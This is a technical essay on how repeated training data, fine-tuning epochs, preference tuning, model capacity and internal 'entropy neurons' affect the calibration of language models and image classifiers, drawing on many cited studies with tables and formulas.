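Ensembles show why this matters. Suppose only tokens A and B can come next, and A follows 73% of the time, so A's logit should exceed B's by 1. Suppose also that memorization has pushed this margin up to 3 in a random half of contexts, chosen independently for each model, and down to −1 in the rest.

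| Prediction | Log loss | Log loss at the best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Average of four models | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| True probabilities | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Averaging four models lowers the loss by 0.27, but the advantage shrinks to 0.03 when the single model and the average each use their best temperature. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting overconfidence, which temperature scaling could have done for a single model. The remaining 0.03 is a real improvement, because averaging partly cancels the random errors, while temperature scaling only shrinks them along with the rest of the logits.

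Real models seem to lose abilities as well as calibration. In Samuel and Charpentier's most repetitive runs, the autoregressive model's benchmark performance fell as it overfitted. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy in mathematics peaked at around 50 epochs and then dropped sharply. Temperature scaling leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, so it could do little to restore these abilities. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble outperformed their best model without strong weight decay by 9% on average across three benchmarks, which suggests that it had learned more from the same text.

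The improvement in loss also seems too large to come from better calibration alone. Temperature scaling would have to lower the loss by 0.32 to match the effect of strong weight decay in Kim and colleagues' projections. It lowered the loss of Guo and colleagues' ResNet by 0.46, but that network had an ECE of 16.5%. The figure of 3.75 comes from models trained for the best number of epochs, before overfitting raised their loss, so it would be surprising if they were as overconfident as the ResNet.

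Fitting a temperature to the regularized models would show whether they are still overconfident or have become underconfident.

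## What does repeated data do to calibration in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can worsen a language model's calibration, and extra epochs can worsen it further, but few experiments separate the effect of repetition from the other effects of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on example answers to a task, with the same log loss as pretraining. Good examples are expensive, so developers often use them more than once. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) lists two epochs for the open model Olmo 3, two or three for DeepSeek-R1, and 15 for LIMO, which was trained on a small set of reasoning examples.

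Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a model will be calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, because log loss rewards true probabilities. They make no such prediction for tuning on rewards or preferences. Their prediction applies to questions like those in the fine-tuning data, and it assumes that the model is close to locally loss-optimal on new questions of that kind. Many passes over a small dataset could make that assumption false.

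### Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) tested two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on tasks such as detecting paraphrases. Both were calibrated on test data similar to their training data, and on less familiar data they were much better calibrated than models without pretraining.

*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) found that RoBERTa was well calibrated at predicting hidden words after pretraining. It argued that fine-tuning all the weights harms calibration because the model forgets features it learned in pretraining. Forgetting could happen in a single epoch, so it is an alternative to repeated data as an explanation for poor calibration after fine-tuning.

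Comparisons of current models show a large loss of calibration after instruction tuning, but they can't identify the cause because the tuning changes the data, the task and often the training method. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), six instruction-tuned models had an average ECE 13.1 percentage points higher than their base versions, although they were 3.7 points more accurate. Adding the chat template, which formats a prompt as a conversation, raised ECE by another 2.7 points without changing any weights, so some of the harm isn't due to how often examples repeat.

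### One, three and five epochs

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* comes closer to isolating repetition because it varies the number of epochs while keeping the data and task the same. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to propose a material's chemical formula. The prompt gave the material's elements, some of its properties and its crystal geometry with the atoms' identities removed.

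Fine-tuning had two stages. The first used 10,000 examples for one epoch, and the second used 4,000 examples with written reasoning for one, three or five epochs. The researchers also varied how many of the examples were monofacts, which in this study were combinations of elements that appeared in only one example.

To measure calibration, they sampled 16 answers to each test question and took the model's probability for a formula to be the share of those answers that gave it. They then computed ECE with ten equal-width bins.

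After one epoch, ECE stayed nearly flat as the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%. After three or five epochs, ECE rose with the share, and the trend was too strong to be plausibly due to chance. The model also identified more of the test materials after one epoch when more of its training examples were monofacts, but after three or five epochs its success rate was roughly the same whatever the share.

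One possible reason is that similar examples with different answers limit the model's confidence. For instance, several training examples that contain iron and oxygen but have different formulas may keep the model less certain about iron and oxygen. If there is only one such example, nothing else in the training set offsets the rise in confidence each time that example is repeated. The study did not test this explanation, and the prompts also differed in other details.

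The five-epoch model also trained five times as long as the one-epoch model. Training length alone can't explain why ECE rose with the share of monofacts, since all the five-epoch runs used the same number of examples and passes. But longer training on fresh examples might have had a similar effect. Testing this would require training a model for one pass over 20,000 different examples.

The measurements have other limits. OpenAI had already tuned gpt-oss-20b after pretraining, so it may have been miscalibrated from the start. The test materials were new additions to a database, and 72% came from combinations of elements that were missing from the training data. This distribution shift was the same for every number of epochs, but the effect of repetition might be smaller on more familiar materials. Sixteen answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. A formula that appears once gets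 an estimated probability of 6%, even if the model's real probability for it is 1%.

### Why a calibrated model must sometimes be wrong

The study's interest in monofacts comes from a theorem about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated language model must hallucinate about as often as its training data contain facts seen only once. Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem and tried to reduce hallucination by making models less calibrated. Apart from terms that are negligible for large datasets, the theorem gives

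$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration}$$

Suppose 10,000 documents each state one fact, and 3,000 of those facts appear only once. The next document then has about a 30% chance of stating a new fact, according to a standard statistical estimate. A calibrated model must therefore give about 30% of its probability to statements that aren't in those documents. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the model can't distinguish them, nearly all of that 30% goes to falsehoods.

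The theorem applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but not to facts that follow from a rule, such as the sum of two numbers, because a model can work those out without having seen them.

Miscalibration also has a different meaning here from the one behind ECE. It compares the probability that a model generates a whole statement with how often that statement occurs in the world. The model's own probabilities *g* sort the statements into bins, and the miscalibration is

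$$\text{Mis}(g,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{B}\sum_{x\in B}\left|\frac{p(B)}{|B|} - g(x)\right|$$

where *p(B)* is the true probability of all the statements in bin *B* and |*B*| is the number of statements in it.

Suppose ten facts are equally common in the world. The training data contain five of them, and the other five are hidden among 1,000 unseen statements.

| Model | Probability of each known fact | Total probability of unseen statements | Miscalibration | Hallucination rate |
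|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | About 50% |
| Repeats only what it has seen | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |

The second model never hallucinates, but it is miscalibrated because it states each known fact twice as often as it should and omits the others. The theorem only sets a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models, so a miscalibrated model may hallucinate less or more.

### Repeating a few examples on purpose

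Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four language models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with details such as a birth date, a college and an employer. In the main experiment, they trained T5-Small normally for the first two thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each in the last third. About 28% of the facts in this training set were monofacts.

Miscalibration rose after the change and stayed high, while the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The model's error rate when prompted for a particular detail stayed about the same. Without the change, that error rate would have continued to fall slowly, so the change also limited recall somewhat.

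Miao and Kearns think repeated data makes the model overconfident in a few facts, so it states those facts more often and guesses less. They warn that the model may also bring up the repeated facts too often.

The 40% figure did not hold for GPT-2, the other architecture tested, which predicts text from left to right like most current language models. Repeats at the beginning of training reduced the GPT-2 models' hallucination rate by 8% to 10%, while repeats late in training increased it. Repeats at both ends had little or no effect on any of the models. More miscalibration therefore did not reliably come with less hallucination.

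This experiment kept the task and the set of facts the same but changed how common the facts were. With ten copies each, the chosen 5% of examples made up about a third of the training data. Even a model that matched those data perfectly, with no overfitting, would state the chosen facts about seven times too often. Running more epochs, by contrast, does not change the relative frequencies.

Repeats that reflected real frequencies did not cause this kind of harm. Miao and Kearns also built training sets in which some facts were naturally more common than others, and treated each fact's frequency in the simulated world as correct. Models learned faster and hallucinated less when more of the facts appeared several times.

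### Why repeating everything equally can leave a model unchanged

Miao and Kearns also tested bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it by counting pairs. If *C(a, b)* is the number of times word *b* follows word *a*, the model's probability is

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b)}{\sum_c C(a,c)}$$

Suppose a director's name precedes "drama" three times and "comedy" once in a list of films. The model gives "drama" a probability of 3/4. Doubling the whole list changes the counts to six and two, and the probability is still 3/4. Doubling only the comedy instead changes the counts to three and two, and the probability of "drama" falls to 3/5.

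In the experiments, giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 film records halved the hallucination rate in some cases, but miscalibration and hallucination both returned to their original levels when every record received the same extra weight.

Training a neural network for more epochs also repeats every example equally often, and doubling the whole dataset doesn't change the average training loss for any given set of weights. But the network approaches the lowest training loss through many small steps, rather than by counting the examples once, and each extra epoch takes it closer.

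A bigram model can store only the frequencies of pairs, so even at its lowest training loss it spreads probability over several possible continuations of the director's name. At its lowest loss, a large network can use the rest of the record to identify the film and assign its genre a probability near 1. The bigram result therefore does not show that repeating everything equally is harmless for a network.

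### More epochs on fewer reasoning examples

Kopiczko and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison of fresh and repeated examples. They fine-tuned base models on long written solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. In their main comparison, every model trained for 51,200 steps with one example per step, so models with fewer examples repeated each one more often. The table shows the results for Olmo3-7B, averaged over two mathematics competitions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

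| Epochs | Different examples | Benchmark accuracy | Training tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% |

Accuracy more than doubled with repetition and stopped improving around when the model had memorized its training examples. But a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, was most accurate after eight epochs and had lost more than half of that accuracy by 128 epochs.

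Meanwhile the log loss on 1,000 held-out solutions rose substantially, and the entropy of the model's predictions on them fell. A widening gap between loss and entropy signals growing overconfidence. Unless the single-epoch model was clearly underconfident, repeating the examples worsened next-token calibration on these solutions.

The result resembles that of Guo and colleagues' image network, whose answers improved while its held-out log loss rose. But most of the improvement here came from the model learning to finish its answers within the 30,000-token limit. The researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong.

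| Epochs | GPQA answers finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Accuracy among finished answers barely changed. This comparison may slightly favor the single-epoch model, which may have finished mainly the easier questions. Even so, repetition seems to have taught the 16-epoch model more about when to stop than about science. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the model was learning a way of working rather than new facts.

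This experiment isolates repetition better than the study of chemical formulas because it kept the number of steps, the task and the source of the data the same. But as in Carrell and colleagues' image experiment, using fewer distinct examples necessarily meant repeating them more. The experiment also used no weight decay, which may have exaggerated the rise in loss.

Kopiczko and colleagues did not measure ECE, and a model that is overconfident in single tokens may not be overconfident in its final answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step, because their answers varied too much between attempts. Repeating data might correct this by making the answers agree more often. Kopiczko and colleagues sampled 16 answers to every competition problem, so they could check this by comparing how often the most common answer appeared with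 how often it was right.

### Does confidence rise because examples repeat or because the model knows them?

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked six language models over ten epochs of fine-tuning for translation, question answering or mathematics. From one epoch to the next, the average log probability of the tokens in an answer rose for 51% to 68% of the test questions, depending on the model and task. Often the answer did not improve. Between the first epoch and the end of training, Llama 3.1-8B became more confident but less accurate on about half of the questions in one question-answering task.

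The study also compared training sets of 100 to 2,000 examples over a fixed 2,500 training steps. The number of examples made a statistically significant difference in only 13 of 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure. This is weak evidence that repetition matters little, because the study measured whether better answers received higher confidence, not whether the confidence was accurate. A model that gives its right answers a probability of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.98 ranks them perfectly but can still be badly overconfident. The test could miss most of the harm that ECE would detect.

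A model's prior knowledge may affect its calibration as much as how often an example repeats. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted multiple-choice science questions by whether an instruction-tuned version of Llama3-8B could already answer them. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different mixtures of the two kinds of question.

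Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose. When all the questions were known, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising. When they were all unknown, accuracy and confidence rose together, and the model separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

The explanation may be the same as for the growth of logits in image classifiers. Once a model answers a training question correctly, it can lower its loss on that question only by becoming more confident. If it doesn't know the answer, it must first change its response. Since the training sets were the same size, a difference in repetition during fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

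But repetition could turn unknown questions into known ones. After several epochs a model may have learned most of its training answers, and further passes would then mainly raise its confidence. This would fit the gpt-oss-20b results, where calibration worsened only after more than one epoch. It also suggests that the safe number of epochs depends on how quickly a model learns its examples, as it did for image classifiers.

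Removing the known questions does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one set of questions and got worse on another.

### Label smoothing in fine-tuning

Label smoothing addresses the rise in confidence directly, because it stops training from rewarding complete certainty. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned several models with and without label smoothing and measured their calibration on MMLU. They smoothed the targets by spreading 10% of the probability over the whole vocabulary.

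| Model | Fine-tuning data | ECE without smoothing | ECE with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu3 | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Llama3-8B | Alpaca | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| Llama3-8B | Tulu3 | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tulu3 | 34.1% | 2.0% |

Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. The choice of fine-tuning data also had a large effect on calibration, even without smoothing. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less varied, which harms calibration on unfamiliar tasks. Their comparison shows that smoothing can reduce overconfidence after fine-tuning, but it does not show how much of that overconfidence came from repeated examples, because the number of epochs did not vary.

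Smoothing helped less in the versions of Llama 3 with one and three billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a large vocabulary combined with a small hidden size, which is the number of values the model uses to compute its logits. If all the other logits are equal, the top one must exceed them by about 14.6 to give its token a probability of 90% in a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, compared with 2.2 in a vocabulary of two. A small model may be unable to produce the differences that a large vocabulary requires, so it is less prone to overconfidence and gains less from smoothing.

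Wang and colleagues apply smoothing or a similar penalty only to examples the model already knows, which they identify by their low loss. On multiple-choice questions, Llama3-8B's average ECE was 65% lower with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning, and 56% lower than with temperature scaling. They update the loss threshold during training, so the penalty can start applying to a new example once the model has learned it. After that point, further repeats would mostly raise the model's confidence.

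## What else could explain why language models are calibrated?

The strongest alternative to the single-pass explanation is that language models have too much training data to memorize, however often they see it. The unpredictability of text and parts of the network that adjust its confidence may also help. The training objective matters too, and its effect is the easiest to isolate because developers often change it after pretraining.

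### The training objective

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, but tuning on preferences usually relies on a different loss.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference tuning, trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A judge has marked one response in each pair, *y*⁺, as better than the other, *y*⁻. The loss is

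$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a response, π_ref is the probability it assigned before this stage, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The loss depends only on how much more the model has come to favour one response over the other, so it doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

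Suppose only two answers are possible, the model starts by giving them equal probability, and judges prefer the first 70% of the time. Even with unlimited fresh comparisons, the expected loss is lowest when the first answer is (7/3)^(1/β) times as likely as the second. If β is 0.1, the first answer is nearly 4,800 times as likely, with a probability of 0.9998.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Any repeated data in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning also affected the supervised model, so it can't explain why the DPO model was worse.

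Repetition during DPO can't explain it either. The public description of Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* lists a single epoch, or about 61,000 pairs. The preference loss on evaluation data was still falling slightly at the end of training. The published figures also imply that β was 0.01 and that the average log probability of whole responses changed as follows.

| Evaluation responses | Before DPO | After DPO |
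|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −263 | −368 |
| Rejected | −263 | −468 |

The model learned to separate good responses from bad ones, but it gave both much less probability than before. Log loss on the preferred responses would have been much worse.

The objective is therefore a more likely cause than repetition, though the supervised and DPO stages also used different data. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the supervised model for one pass each, one with log loss on the preferred responses and the other with DPO on the preference pairs those responses came from.

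*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also attributes overconfidence to changes made after pretraining. It describes a shift in the model's final probabilities and another in the processing that produces them. Its remedy uses the base model's predictions, rather than labelled answers, to choose a temperature for the tuned model.

But the objective can't explain why base language models are better calibrated than the image classifiers of 2017, because both trained on log loss.

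### Data relative to the size of the model

A network can assign probability near 1 to all its training labels only if it has enough capacity to memorize them. Image classifiers often have plenty of capacity for this, while language models have much less relative to the size of their training data.

| Model | Parameters | Training examples | Examples per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 | 1.7 million | 45,000 images | 0.03 |
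| Largest model of Kadavath and colleagues | 52 billion | 850 billion tokens | 16 |
| Largest Pythia | 12 billion | 207 billion distinct tokens | 17 |
| Smallest Pythia | 14 million | 207 billion distinct tokens | 15,000 |

Recording which of 100 classes an image belongs to takes 6.6 bits, so the ResNet would need less than 0.2 bits per parameter to record every training label. The largest Pythia model has a log loss of about 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, per token on new web text. If its loss on the training text was similar, recording everything it couldn't predict would take about 57 bits per parameter. Software usually stores a parameter in 16 or 32 bits, so this model could not memorize its whole corpus even with unlimited passes.

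Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, worked out how this ratio affects logistic regression. They assumed that logistic regression could represent the true probabilities exactly, which rules out the kind of miscalibration in Błasiok and colleagues' example of two overlapping classes. They also studied the weights that minimize training loss, which training would approach given unlimited passes.

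Even then, the model is overconfident. Let *w*\* be the true weights and *ŵ* the learned ones, which differ from *w*\* by an error *e*. With many parameters, the error is mostly at right angles to *w*\*, so it makes the learned weights longer and the logits too large. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, then among new examples with a predicted logit of *s*, the average true logit is roughly

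$$\frac{s}{1+\|e\|^2/\|w^*\|^2}$$

If the squared length of the error is a quarter of the squared length of the true weights, the true logit is on average 80% of the predicted logit.

The error shrinks as examples are added. With *n* examples and *d* parameters, both large, and *d*/*n* small, Bai and colleagues proved that for any predicted probability *p* above one half,

$$p - \text{actual frequency} \;\approx\; C_p\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0$$

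For true weights of length 1, their formula implies that events given an 80% chance happen about 78.5% of the time with 100 examples per parameter, and about 73% of the time with 20. Simulations with 100 parameters closely matched the theory. Regularization generally reduces this overconfidence. The model is also not always overconfident. When they replaced the logistic curve with a specially designed one, it was slightly underconfident for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

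This is the best theoretical support for the capacity explanation, because it shows that even unlimited passes do little harm when data are plentiful. It also shows a limit of the single-pass argument, since weights learned from one pass over a small dataset also contain errors that can make the logits too large.

The formula does not apply directly to language models. With 17 examples per parameter, logistic regression would be overconfident by about eight percentage points on its 80% predictions, whereas no Pythia model that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested had an ECE above 1.6%. Parameters in a deep network are not equivalent to those in logistic regression, and Pythia was trained with weight decay and few passes over its data. Some later image models were also well calibrated despite having far more parameters than training images, so the ratio of examples to parameters can't be the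 only influence on calibration.

The two explanations make opposite predictions in two kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | If the single pass matters | If capacity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, many passes over a large corpus | Overconfident | Calibrated |
| Large model, one pass over a small corpus | Calibrated | Overconfident |

Existing results offer some support for each. LeNet made many passes over its images and was only mildly miscalibrated, as the capacity explanation predicts. But the networks that Carrell and colleagues trained on 10,000 images were large enough to fit every image, and they still had a low test ECE during the first pass and became overconfident only when the images were repeated.

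Perhaps repetition does serious harm only when training makes many passes over the data and the model has many parameters per unique token. In the formula from *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, the extra loss from repetition depends on the number of extra passes multiplied by the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. This product is small if either factor is small. For the largest Pythia model it is about 0.03, which implies an extra loss of only 0.0004 bits per byte. We can't tell from models like this which factor prevents the harm, because both are small.

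### The randomness of text

Most image collections give each photograph one label, but similar passages of text continue in different ways. Suppose a model can't tell a group of contexts apart, and one of two possible words follows in a share *f* of them. The training loss is lowest when the margin between the two logits is

$$m^* = \log\frac{f}{1-f}$$

The best margin is 4.6 when *f* is 0.99 and has no limit when *f* is 1, so one conflicting example in a hundred is enough to stop the logits from growing indefinitely, even over many epochs. Label smoothing also limits the margin, but the developer chooses that limit. Here the limit depends on the data, and is the margin at which the model's probability matches the frequency.

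This protection fails if the model can tell the contexts apart. After a few hundred tokens, almost every context in a corpus is unique, so a large enough network could use some detail of the context to recall what came next. The more random the outcomes are, the more overconfident this makes the network. As Bai and colleagues point out, a classifier that separates its training data perfectly gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, which is overconfident unless the true labels are almost certain. The network in the earlier example, which memorized labels with a 90–10 split, was right on 82% of new images. With a 70–30 split, it would be just as confident but right only 58% of the time.

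Bai and colleagues also ran a small experiment with random labels. They fitted logistic regression to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, then replaced each label with one drawn at random from the fitted model's probabilities and fitted the regression again. The classifier was overconfident both times, and more so with the random labels. The comparison is flawed because the random labels came from a logistic model and the real ones did not. Still, it provides no evidence that random labels alone keep a classifier calibrated.

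Wang, Hu and colleagues found that repeating text mainly harmed predictions of uncertain tokens, which supports the same conclusion. Good calibration doesn't require random labels, since Carrell and colleagues' networks trained on fresh data were well calibrated even though each image had one fixed label.

An artificial language with known probabilities would allow a better test. Researchers could train two models on the same contexts for many epochs. The first model would see the same continuation of each context every time, while the second would see a newly sampled one in each epoch. If only the first model became overconfident, repeating contexts would be harmless as long as the continuations were new, which would considerably narrow the single-pass explanation.

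### Parts of the network that adjust confidence

Some neurons in language models seem mainly to adjust confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which change how spread out a model's probabilities are but rarely change its top answer.

These neurons work indirectly. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers, the residual stream. After the last layer, a step called layer normalization rescales this list to a standard size, and the unembedding matrix turns it into logits. An entropy neuron adds a large value in a direction that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. The value barely affects the logits directly, but it makes the list longer, so normalization shrinks everything else. If the rest of the list has length |*x*| and the neuron adds an amount *a* at right angles to it,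 the effect is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of

$$T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{a^2}{|x|^2}}$$

If *a* equals |*x*|, the temperature is 1.41. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, this lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.58. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, the adjustment can differ between tokens.

In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the 768 directions to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to these. To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average values and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the test with the normalization held fixed, which removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen ones. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models.

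One neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents a very large loss when the model is confident and wrong. It is especially active when a passage appears twice in the same prompt, which makes the second copy easy to predict. Limiting the neuron's activity in these cases reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. This result concerns repetition within a prompt, not repeated training data.

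Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move closer to these frequencies, much as a forecaster with no other information would give the base rate.

Confidence also changes across the last few layers. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer of Phi-2, a small language model, as it answered MMLU questions.

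| Layers of Phi-2 | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 26 | Rises from near chance, then levels off | Starts to rise near the end |
| 26 to 28 | Nearly constant | Rises to a peak |
| 28 to 31 | Nearly constant | Falls |

The model therefore reaches an answer first and corrects its confidence afterwards. Two Llama models and Mistral-7B showed similar patterns. The peak may partly reflect the method, because training optimizes the unembedding matrix only for the final layer.

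Joshi and colleagues then averaged the directions in which the last three layers changed the residual stream. Adding a little more of this average direction lowered Phi-2's ECE without reducing its accuracy. A direction calculated from humanities questions also worked on questions in other subjects, but the method did not work on Mistral or Llama 2. The direction was not concentrated in the part of the residual stream that entropy neurons use, so the late correction probably involves other components too.

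These components are more likely to be how training calibrates the model than the underlying cause of its calibration. Entropy neurons have unusually large weights even though weight decay penalizes large weights, so Stolfo and colleagues infer that training keeps them because they improve the model's predictions.

Repeated data could remove that benefit. Once a model predicts every training example correctly, a higher temperature can only increase the training loss, so further training should weaken whatever keeps confidence down. Architecture alone doesn't prevent this. Vision transformers also normally end with layer normalization, yet the one that Carrell and colleagues trained on repeated images became badly overconfident.

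Joshi and colleagues leave open how the late correction develops during pretraining. Researchers could study this by training two identical language models, one on fresh text and one on repeated text, and tracking their entropy neurons and late layers. If these components weakened as the repeated-data model became overconfident, their weakening would be part of how repetition harms calibration. If they instead stayed equally active and kept the model calibrated through many epochs, they would be an alternative to the single-pass explanation.
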